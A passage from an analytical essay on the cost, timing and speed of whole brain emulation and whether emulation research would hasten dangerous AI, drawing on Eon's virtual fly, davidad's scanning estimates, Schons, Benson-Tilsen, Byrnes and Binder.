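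Maps of the fly brain have kept improving. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a complete map of the male fly's brain, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the full map at more than 166,000 neurons. Software engineers soon got a model built on the map to run the video game Doom, but that doesn't test whether the model works the way a fly's brain does.

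The biggest recent advance in mouse work is in computing. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, since nobody has a full wiring map of any mouse's cortex. The simulation may be very useful for studying epilepsy, but it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

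### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, grooming itself and feeding, next to a display of its digital brain. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the world's first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. A couple of days later, chief executive Michael Andregg wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", which, if true, would mean emulation had come much closer.

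The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Eon joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built, and ran them in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the model's roughly 140,000 simplified neurons for 15 milliseconds.
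3. The software reads a few output neurons that Eon picked by hand and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers that already know how to walk and groom move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore chose from a few behaviours, and the body model carried them out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the equivalent of the spinal cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledged most of this in a technical post. It called the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" and said that nobody should take the work as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour.

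Neuroscientists made the same criticism with another demonstration. *The digital sphinx*, a paper written to rebut Eon's claim, connects a model of a worm's brain to a model of a fly's body, a deliberately absurd combination, and trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It too produced convincing fly-like behaviour. Because training can produce lifelike movement even with the wrong brain, such movement is very weak evidence that a model reproduces the animal's own.

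Andregg has replied that uploading has levels and isn't all or nothing. That may be reasonable, but by the same standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024. Carboncopies responded to the affair by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria, which Zanichelli and colleagues also say the field lacks. Shiu co-wrote their report and is a senior scientist at Eon, so the disagreement is partly among people who know the models' limits well.

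Eon says it wants to emulate a mouse brain next. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* gives Eon's target as within two years and calls it ambitious, "to put it generously". Eon would need a wiring map of the mouse brain, which nobody has yet made and which would be five hundred times larger than the fly's. The fly demonstration was useful engineering, but it gives little reason to expect human emulation sooner.

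### What it would cost to scan a person

Davidad's figure of $120 billion for microscopes comes from a short calculation in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*:

1. The human central nervous system takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of tissue.
2. A light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second. One microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years.
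3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

This leaves out research, staff and running costs. Elsewhere in the dialogue, one participant puts the whole project at about $500 billion and 15 years. With one microscope per square metre, the machines would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, roughly the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada.

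Mass production should lower the price. If each doubling of output cut the cost per microscope by a fifth, the last ones would cost less than 2 per cent as much as the first. Speed matters just as much, since microscopes that worked ten times as fast would cut the number needed by a factor of ten. Nobody has yet combined the fastest existing light-sheet optics with the best expansion chemistry at the resolution needed, but if engineers could, about 16,000 microscopes might scan a brain in a year for roughly $4 billion.

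Imaging with X-rays could be cheaper still. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which pass through much thicker pieces of tissue than light does. One synchrotron beamline now images a cubic millimetre in about 600 seconds. Davidad assumes research will make this ten times faster, in which case one beamline would take about 3,000 years to image the expanded brain. Three hundred beamlines could do it in ten years and, at $10 million each, would cost $3 billion. Without the tenfold improvement, the beamlines needed to finish in ten years would cost about $35 billion. The researcher Logan Collins has estimated that a synchrotron could image a whole human brain in about one year, which davidad thinks is too optimistic.

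The saving depends on the unproven assumption that the size and shape of a synapse reveal which receptors it contains, and how many. X-rays show shapes but can distinguish very few molecular labels, so the receptors would have to be inferred. Davidad would test the assumption by using expansion microscopy on samples from every part of the brain, and would use the results to interpret the X-ray images. He doubts that shape will reveal enough, because he thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative numbers of receptors. If he is right, preserving what a researcher knows would require the expensive method.

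Even labelling enough proteins is a problem. Davidad guesses that at least dozens of kinds of membrane protein matter, far more than there are label colours that are easy to tell apart. Technicians might repeatedly wash out one set of labels and apply another, or mark each kind of protein with its own combination of colours. Davidad gives about 70 per cent odds that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about 30 per cent for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

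Tracing the neurons used to look even more expensive than imaging them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse wiring map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing mistakes. Since then, Google has released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that reduces the human work about eightyfold, and the non-profit E11 Bio has found a way to give neurons distinct colour codes. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. Scaling up to a person at today's equipment prices, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, close to davidad's figure.

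### When emulation could arrive, compared with AI

Schons expects the first accurate emulations to be of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as zebrafish larvae or fruit flies. He thinks one could be ready in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

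Even the optimistic date is for emulations that would fall short of what the safety proposal needs. Researchers will probably have to pool data from many brains, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality. A generic emulation wouldn't have an alignment researcher's years of experience, and nobody could vouch for its motives based on what they knew of a particular person.

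More money could bring these dates forward. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so nobody has seen how fast the field would move with resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But a small field can't absorb billions of dollars at once, and it has to train people in skills that take years to learn.

Most forecasts for advanced AI are earlier, though they vary enormously:

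- Besides OpenAI's target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher, there is a forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a more demanding one.
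- The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports much later dates. Among those who answered on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, chose 2047. Their definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

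The Institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of these forecasts is for superintelligence, which could arrive soon after the milestones they describe or much later.

Human emulation would arrive about twenty years after advanced AI on the fast forecasts, and at about the same time on the slow ones if Schons's optimistic date holds. Even then, emulations would need some time to be useful. If emulations with a speed-up of 5 arrived in 2048, the formula in the first section implies that they would take until about 2054 to do as much work as an equally large biological team that started in 2026, so superintelligence would have to arrive no earlier than that for them to catch up.

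### After human-level AI

AI might close part of the gap by doing the neuroscience. Schons expects it to speed up some steps extraordinarily but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of stages, each of which depends on the one before. Even if an AI plans the experiments, chemistry still takes time and brain tissue is no quicker to handle.

Even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, with enough money and machinery to do everything possible in parallel, learning the rules might take three to twelve months. Each batch of neurons has to mature, and researchers would want at least one more batch to check what they learned from the first. Scanning and emulating a mouse to test the method might take two to four months, and preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain another two to four. These steps mostly have to happen in order, because a flawed scan of a person would destroy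 the brain and could not be repeated. Together they would take seven to twenty months, or about a year if things go well.

A cautious project would take longer, because it might test monkeys before people and would need more than a week to learn whether an emulation stays sane for a year. Very capable AI could shorten the schedule by simulating the chemistry of synapses accurately enough to replace most of the experiments. A year's delay would exceed the two to nine months that the leading company has available in Greenblatt's Plan C.

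### What it would cost to run one

The nearest thing to a running human brain is a simulation completed in 2024 at Fudan University in China. It included all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train AI models. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took some ten hours to simulate. Most of the delay came from moving signals between chips rather than calculating what the neurons would do. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has.

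Schons estimates that emulating a human brain at ordinary speed would take one to three petabytes of memory and about 20,000 GPUs. The memory largely determines the number of chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one to three petabytes takes about 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Emulating synapses that can learn takes extra memory to record their changes, but programmers may be able to save as much by storing numbers less precisely and dropping the weakest synapses. A range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s therefore seems reasonable, though no one has tested these savings in a human-scale emulation.

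An H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the emulation runs at five times human speed on the same chips, each hour it experiences costs $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of a highly paid biological researcher's time. The emulation would also spend some of its hours asleep, unless someone finds a way to remove the need for sleep.

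Emulations compare less favourably with AI systems. If a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s per copy, the chips that run one emulated researcher could run more than a thousand copies of the model. Emulations would be worth the extra chips only if they had something the models lack, such as better judgement or motives people have more reason to trust.

These prices are for mid-2020s chips, so they apply if AI brings emulation forward by decades. If emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons hopes, twenty more years of hardware development could make it far cheaper.

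### What sets the speed limit

A detailed brain simulation moves forward in steps, each covering 100 microseconds of the brain's time. In the simplest design, every chip has to finish its share of one step and exchange signals with the others before any of them can begin the next. The machine therefore has 100 microseconds to complete each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times.

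With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons. A moderately detailed neuron model takes about 345 operations per step, so each chip must do roughly 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do that in about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for updating synapses and sending signals. That is tight but might be possible. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

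Adding chips speeds up the emulation only to a point. With 40,000 chips, the neuron calculations would take about 6 microseconds, but the emulation would cost twice as much per hour and the chips would still need time to communicate. At a hundred times human speed, each step has to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. At a thousand times, the speed Hanson expects for a typical em, each step has to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a computer the size of a warehouse couldn't keep all its parts in step.

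Hanson assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed. This is reasonable while engineers can divide the work among more chips, but spending more can't remove the communication delay between chips, so his assumption is much too optimistic for a machine of this design.

Several changes could raise the limit:

- Simpler neurons would need fewer operations. The trouble is that nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation can do without.
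- Signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of a real brain. A simulation that placed neighbouring neurons on the same chip could let distant chips exchange messages less often.
- Specialised hardware could put memory and processing closer together, so that the whole brain fits into a much smaller machine.
- Developers could train a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. Carlsmith has estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations per second may be enough to match the brain's abilities, roughly ten thousand times fewer than Schons's figure for simulating it. But the smaller network would be partly a learned imitation, with the same doubt about whether it would behave like the person in new situations.

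Five times human speed is therefore a reasonable estimate for an early emulation on current kinds of hardware, and later ones could be considerably faster. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead gives twenty years of thinking time, compared with four thousand years at a thousandfold speed-up.

Twenty years is about half a scientific career, and giving one emulated researcher that much time would cost around $1.4 billion in chip rental. By one forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run only 20 emulations, which would do 400 researcher-years of work during the four-year lead. A hundred biological researchers could do as much in that time for a tiny fraction of the price, although each would have only four years to follow a line of thought, rather than twenty.

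## Whether work on emulation brings dangerous AI closer

Emulation is meant to provide more thinking time before superintelligence, but the research it requires could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Salamon raised this problem in the talk where she argued for emulation. Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. Advances in all three also speed up brain-like AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help, but she didn't know whether the money would speed up emulation more than AI.

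People at workshops held after the Singularity Summit had the same worry. They wished emulation could come first, but couldn't see how to develop it without somebody building brain-inspired AI along the way. That AI would lack the human upbringing and faithfully copied human emotions that make emulation attractive.

Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were more hopeful. According to Carboncopies, they concluded that emulation research may not help AI research very much, because copying a brain need not depend on understanding its algorithms. Much of the later dispute has been about whether anyone can copy a brain with so little understanding.

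### Harm until the last step

In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of human enhancement, argued that emulation research is harmful by default because of the partial successes that would come before a finished emulation. He thinks a finished, faithful emulation would have a solid chance of getting humanity safely past the arrival of AI, and would probably be worth its large risks.

A partial brain emulation, in his sense, doesn't have to think, talk or resemble a person. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one. His argument has four steps:

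1. An emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain. Some are much harder to study than others, so scientists will master them at different times.
2. A project that is getting close to a powerful emulation will therefore already be able to reproduce some of what makes brains powerful.
3. AI companies are very good at finding uses for such knowledge. They can combine it with ordinary machine learning, and they don't need the result to be human.
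4. AI therefore becomes more capable before anyone has an emulation to trust.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would leave the world worse off. A project that ran out of money at 90 per cent would have helped AI developers a great deal and alignment researchers hardly at all. He admits that he is not an expert in neuroscience and that he formed these views recently.

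One reader replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse is no threat to anybody. Benson-Tilsen answered that somebody else could take the model of the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. The reader also doubted that this would make much difference, since AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brains. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the plan assumes human brains can do something important that AI systems still can't. If so, a successful project has to put that ability into a computer, where others may be able to take it.

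This is a good reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want them for their motives. An emulated researcher no smarter than the best AI system could still be useful if people had better reason to trust her. A project to emulate such a researcher might then give AI developers little they didn't already have.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

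An emulation project could fill the gaps in its recordings by training the model, which means adjusting the unknown quantities until it behaves as intended. Researchers have already trained models of the fly brain on behaviour or task performance.

Benson-Tilsen thinks this weakens the safety case for emulation. Measuring whether a model is useful is much easier than measuring whether it works like a human mind, so training will tend to produce useful mechanisms whether or not a brain uses them. He imagines a model that matches a person closely for thirty seconds but becomes less human as it learns, because its learning rules came from training rather than from a brain. AI developers would also have learned from the project how to turn an incomplete copy of a brain into a capable system.

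Training a model to match recordings of real neurons should be safer than training it to perform tasks, because it at least rewards resemblance to those neurons. Where recordings are missing, Zanichelli and colleagues would infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, but Benson-Tilsen notes that their main example shows only that a synapse's size predicts its strength. The example doesn't show how neurons change over the hours and days in which a person learns something.

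### Secrecy, and copying without understanding

Benson-Tilsen doubts that any project could keep its partial results secret for the many years needed to complete an emulation. Staff take their knowledge to new jobs, and competitors benefit just from learning that something is possible. The workforce would also be large. Binder, in the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that building the microscopes and scanning one human brain in a year would take roughly 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak.

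Another idea is to copy the brain without learning how it works. With a good enough scanner, a project might record every atom and simulate them all. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is logically possible but argues that every practical proposal saves effort by leaving something out, and scientists have to understand the brain to know what they can leave out. Steven Byrnes makes the same point with the 1972 video game Pong. He says that even the fastest modern computer couldn't simulate Pong's individual transistors quickly enough for anyone to play it, so engineers have to work from the game's logic.

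The tools for emulation are also a problem, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex. A project could leave out the brain's learning rules, but Benson-Tilsen expects the resulting one-minute person to be about as useful as a modern language model.

### Which parts of the brain to map

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim for a true human emulation, but disagrees about some of the work that would contribute to one. He wants to judge each activity by what it would teach people. He takes the danger seriously because he thinks AI modelled on the brain may be the most plausible route to AGI, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*.

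Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, divides the brain into two kinds of region. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain much of the machinery for innate drives, including social ones, so they help determine which goals the learning regions acquire. Someone who understood only the learning algorithms could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to decode the drives first and the cortex as late as possible. He complains that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are working in the opposite order.

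Byrnes expects wiring maps to help mostly with the drives. A map of the cortex mainly shows what an animal has already learned, much as the parameters of a trained AI model do, and gives only indirect clues about how the learning happened. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so scientists can study its learning rules in a small sample, and they already have a map of a cubic millimetre. The regions behind the drives are less uniform, with a few thousand groups of neurons that have different functions. Byrnes says that researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, so it would help a lot to know which groups to study first.

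Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose a $150 million American programme to map five small mammal brains in five years. The programme would start with a male mouse, then add a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies, so comparing the brains might reveal which circuits produce social behaviour. AI developers could then use those circuits as a guide when designing what their systems learn to pursue.

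That would still leave much to learn about humans. A circuit that bonds a vole to its mate might reveal little about human compassion, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Marblestone and Payne also promise benefits beyond alignment, including help with brain-inspired chips and training in brain-inspired AI engineering, and they would publish the whole map, including the cortex. Benson-Tilsen fears that this would make it easier to build a mouse-like AI, but he is much less sure about the harm from wiring maps than from a full emulation project.

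Byrnes also sees a possible benefit for emulation if scientists complete a human wiring map before they understand the brain's algorithms. Emulation might then arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI, and with secrecy and luck there might be a few years with emulation but no brain-like AI. Brain-like AI would probably still come first, because its developers could replace any part they didn't understand with an artificial one, while an emulation project would have to reproduce the original. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for human wiring maps in the 2030s, but in his 2026 exchange with Benson-Tilsen he spoke of a basic one in about 2040, or 2050 if money was short.

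Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think the risk depends on the order of discoveries, though they are concerned with risk from the emulations themselves. They tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. They expect this order to produce a larger initial population of emulations, and they think emulations would arrive more gradually if they came earlier, because computers would be slower.

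Eckersley and Sandberg also favour open research and free software, if people can secure the computers that run emulations. They think openness could make matters worse if computer security is hopeless. Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests another drawback of openness that good security wouldn't remove, because AI companies wouldn't have to steal a partial emulation that its developers had already published.

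### Delaying AI or solving alignment

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both want to delay AI and to solve alignment. Byrnes suggested that they might disagree mainly about how to weigh these goals against each other, and Benson-Tilsen thought that might be right. Byrnes doesn't believe that governments can stop basic AI research everywhere, so he thinks somebody will have to solve alignment eventually. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI in return for research that is likely to help with alignment. Benson-Tilsen has little hope of a solution soon and puts more value on time. In an example that he admitted might be unfair to Byrnes, he said that shortening a 30-year pause by two years would not be worth an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years.

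Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also differ on past mistakes. Many researchers have claimed that their work would speed up AI slightly and help alignment much more, and the results have often been bad. Benson-Tilsen compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere but nobody can tell which car it is. Byrnes thinks people can learn from the failures. One common mistake was publishing an idea because alignment required it, without noticing that building AGI required it too. He looks for questions that AI developers can ignore, such as what a system should find rewarding. Benson-Tilsen suspects that work avoiding the core of intelligence is safe partly because it won't solve the problem.

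If each extra year before superintelligence lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, a project that brought superintelligence two years closer would have to lower the risk by more than four points in some other way to be worthwhile. A project that brought it one day closer would need to lower the risk by only about 0.005 of a point. Two people who value time equally could therefore disagree about wiring maps because one fears the maps would bring superintelligence years closer and the other expects a difference of days.

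### The one-day estimate

Binder's memo puts the loss from $100 million of emulation funding at about a day. The calculation, in an appendix that Binder prepared with help from the AI model Claude, is short:

time lost = neuroscience's share of AI progress × (funding ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × one year

Binder estimates that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress and that $1 billion to $2 billion a year is spent on neuroscience relevant to computation. On these figures, spending $100 million, about 7 per cent of a year's total, would make AI arrive 0.8 days sooner.

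The 3 per cent is based partly on the history of deep learning. By a generous count, neuroscience influenced about 20 per cent of the major advances, but only about 5 per cent of those in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. Even a famous link between the two fields began in computer science, where researchers developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from predictions of reward, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found dopamine signals that matched it.

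Binder also models a case in which deep learning gets stuck and neuroscience supplies a missing idea. A 20 per cent chance per decade of an idea that saves five years saves an average of one year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share to 10 per cent. The last row below also assumes, though Binder does not, that money spent on emulation is ten times as likely as other neuroscience funding to produce the idea.

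| Assumptions | Share of AI progress | Share of yearly neuroscience spending | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Binder's high estimate | 10% | 10% | About 4 days |
| A missing idea | 10% | 7% | About 2.6 days |
| A missing idea, with emulation money ten times as likely to find it | 10% | 7%, counted ten times | About 26 days |

The spending figure is uncertain because elsewhere in the memo Binder gives $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience and $2 billion to $4 billion for the part relevant to computation. Using the lowest figure would raise the central estimate to about two days, so the inconsistency doesn't change the conclusion much.

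The averages hide much uncertainty. A loss of 0.8 days could mean that AI certainly arrives 0.8 days sooner, or that there is a one-in-2,300 chance of losing five years. The history is also weak evidence against Benson-Tilsen, who agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet advanced enough to have much worth taking. He is worried about a project that gets close to success, which no past project has done.

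A project of that kind would cost far more than $100 million. At $30 billion, within the range of Schons's optimistic estimate, it would spend as much as the relevant parts of neuroscience do in about 20 years. If the formula still held at that scale, AI would arrive about seven months sooner, or two years sooner if neuroscience's share of progress is 10 per cent. These figures may be too high, because much of the money would go into microscopes and other equipment, or too low, if the most useful discoveries come near the end of the project. Binder's estimate is a good reason not to worry much about a modest grant, but it doesn't show that someone could safely finish an emulation.

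### Flourish

Binder also cites AI companies' spending as evidence that neuroscience contributes little. The companies spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research, and they would presumably be putting tens of billions into studying brains if that were a much better investment. Binder concedes that companies may neglect research that takes a long time to pay off.

Some investors have now made a bet of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (June 2026) reported that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos. Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than large language models. Its founder, Thomas Reardon, has recruited more than 20 specialists to look for the basic algorithms of natural intelligence, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може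 стати застарілим*. They are buying electron microscopes and concentrating on cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex.

This is close to the research that Byrnes most wants to postpone. Flourish is also working on memory systems modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, so that AI models can keep learning while people use them. In Pulse 2.0's *Flourish*, Reardon says the company has already built models that can learn continuously. The article puts the full research effort at five to ten years and reports that some experts doubt that intelligence has a single core algorithm.

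The investment shows that somebody is ready to use partial brain emulations, but not that they will work. RBC-Ukraine also repeats a claim that the fruit fly's neural network was ten times as efficient as a transformer. Such a result would matter only if it held up in systems that do the work of large language models.

Over five to ten years, $500 million is $50 million to $100 million a year. Binder puts worldwide funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions, so a single company may be spending more on the brain's algorithms than the whole emulation field spends on copying brains. Emulation research might therefore make little difference to what AI developers learn, but Benson-Tilsen replies that it can still add to the harm, especially if an unusually able team makes discoveries that Flourish would have missed. He makes an exception for the case where Flourish or another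 group has worked out the dangerous algorithms but hasn't yet built a dangerous AI. Emulation researchers would then have few dangerous discoveries left to reveal, and rushing to finish an emulation might be worth trying.

### What would settle the dispute

Flourish may provide some of the best evidence. Independent researchers could add a learning rule that Flourish finds in the brain to a standard AI model, then compare the result with the best conventional design using the same amount of compute. Repeated failures to improve on that design would support Binder's low estimate. A large gain from one small circuit would be a serious warning about what a more complete emulation could reveal.

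Byrnes's claim about wiring maps is also testable. Researchers could look for AI advances that depended on the existing map of mouse cortex. Before the first map of a whole mouse brain comes out, AI researchers could write down what they expect to learn from its cortex, then check their predictions a few years later. To test whether the map could help with alignment, neuroscientists could use it to identify circuits for social behaviour, then see whether switching them on and off has the effects they predicted. A harder test is whether an AI system trained with a reward modelled on those circuits treats people better in situations it wasn't trained for.

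The zebrafish recordings could show how much emulation depends on training to fill gaps in the measurements. If wiring and measured properties of neurons are enough to predict most of the larva's activity, a careful project might need little training. If modellers get good results only by training on behaviour, Benson-Tilsen's concern about inhuman mechanisms becomes more serious.

Results from small animals can't fully test his main claim, because he expects the greatest danger from a project that is nearly able to emulate a person. By the time a project had clear evidence that he was right, AI developers might already have what they needed. So funders would have to decide in advance which results from flies, fish and mice would make them stop funding the work.

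## What extra time is worth and what it costs

Speeding up AI slightly to build emulations makes sense only if the emulations then do a great deal of useful research. But an emulated researcher would spend much of her extra time waiting for events in the outside world. A year gained by running researchers faster is therefore worth less than a year gained by building superintelligence later, although delay has its own drawbacks.

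### Fast thinkers still wait for experiments

Alignment research includes thinking, which goes faster on a faster mind. It also includes training runs and safety tests, which take just as long whoever is waiting for the result. Let f be the share of an ordinary project's duration that a faster mind can't shorten, and let s be the speed-up. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

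Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. The table applies it to Salamon's four-year lead, both at the likely speed of an early emulation and at her thousandfold speed. The results are in years of progress at the ordinary pace. The shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured f for alignment research.

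| Share that can't be sped up | 5 times human speed | 1,000 times human speed | Limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 4,000 years | None |
| 1% | 19 years | 364 years | 400 years |
| 10% | 14 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 8 years | 8 years |

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, a researcher running at five times human speed completes about 14 years of ordinary research during the four-year lead. She experiences those four years as 20, and spends about 13 of them thinking and 7 waiting. At a thousand times human speed, she completes about 40 years of ordinary research but spends more than 3,900 of her 4,000 years waiting. Her operators could save computing power by switching her off while she waits, but that wouldn't make the results come any sooner.

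Computers would be slow relative to a sped-up emulated researcher, which Salamon counts as an advantage. This does help the researcher supervise AI systems, but it also means a longer wait for experiments. At a thousand times human speed, a month-long training run would take 83 years of the researcher's time.

She could make less of her work depend on waiting. She could use the long gaps between results to plan each experiment more carefully, get more out of old data or work on theory. She could also run many experiments at once, but both she and the experiments need chips. Schons estimates that one emulation running at ordinary speed needs about 20,000 GPUs. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, each emulation it adds leaves less computing power for experiments.

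More chips wouldn't remove all of the waiting either, because many computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to finish any one of them much sooner. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

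### Work that has to happen in order

Some thinking also has to be done in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares imagines an alignment problem that takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can split 900 of those years into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

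In Soares's example, researchers have just enough time if AGI is 26 years away. If someone brings AGI two years closer, the researchers fail, even if in return they finish all 900 years of the work that can be divided among them. Soares uses the example against people who justify capabilities research by saying that it advances alignment more. He thinks they use up irreplaceable years to get more of the work that was never the bottleneck.

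In this example, copying researchers at ordinary speed would help with the 900 years but would not shorten the four long pieces. Faster minds would help with both. At five times human speed, a 25-year piece takes five calendar years if it is pure thought and seven if a tenth of it can't be sped up, both longer than a four-year lead. An extra calendar year adds only one year to each researcher's work, but it also adds a year for everything else, including experiments and negotiations between governments. Enhanced researchers might also help by needing fewer steps to reach the answer.

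Soares expects theoretical work to be the most sequential. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without some researcher spending years alone rebuilding the basic concepts. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide up, because many people can do it at the same time. He also thinks that a talented newcomer to alignment tends to start a new line of research rather than shorten someone else's. More people can still raise the chance that one line succeeds, but each line needs a minimum amount of time.

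One objection is that Soares draws his examples from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering often goes much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The usual answer is that engineers can divide a problem once somebody has worked out what would count as a solution, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. The disagreement over how much of the work is sequential is therefore partly about how well people already understand the problem.

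Some sequential work may need new people. Soares suspects that a field sometimes has to train a generation in a half-right theory before that generation can see its flaws and replace it. An emulation project could imitate this by restarting a saved copy of a young researcher and teaching her the theory. She would come to it fresh, but as the same person she might repeat the same mistake. To get a really different mind, the project would have to scan someone else, which Schons expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

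Trammell raises the related worry that AI researchers copied from one model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This weakens Salamon's argument that copies of one person would coordinate easily, because people who agree readily can also make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks developers may eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, since AI models are easier to modify than brains.

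The same limits apply to research on AI capabilities. Economic models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then build them, then test them. If better tools for dividing up research arrive too slowly, automation may speed up AI progress without causing an intelligence explosion. Every plan for alignment would then have more calendar time than those models imply.

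### Early time and late time

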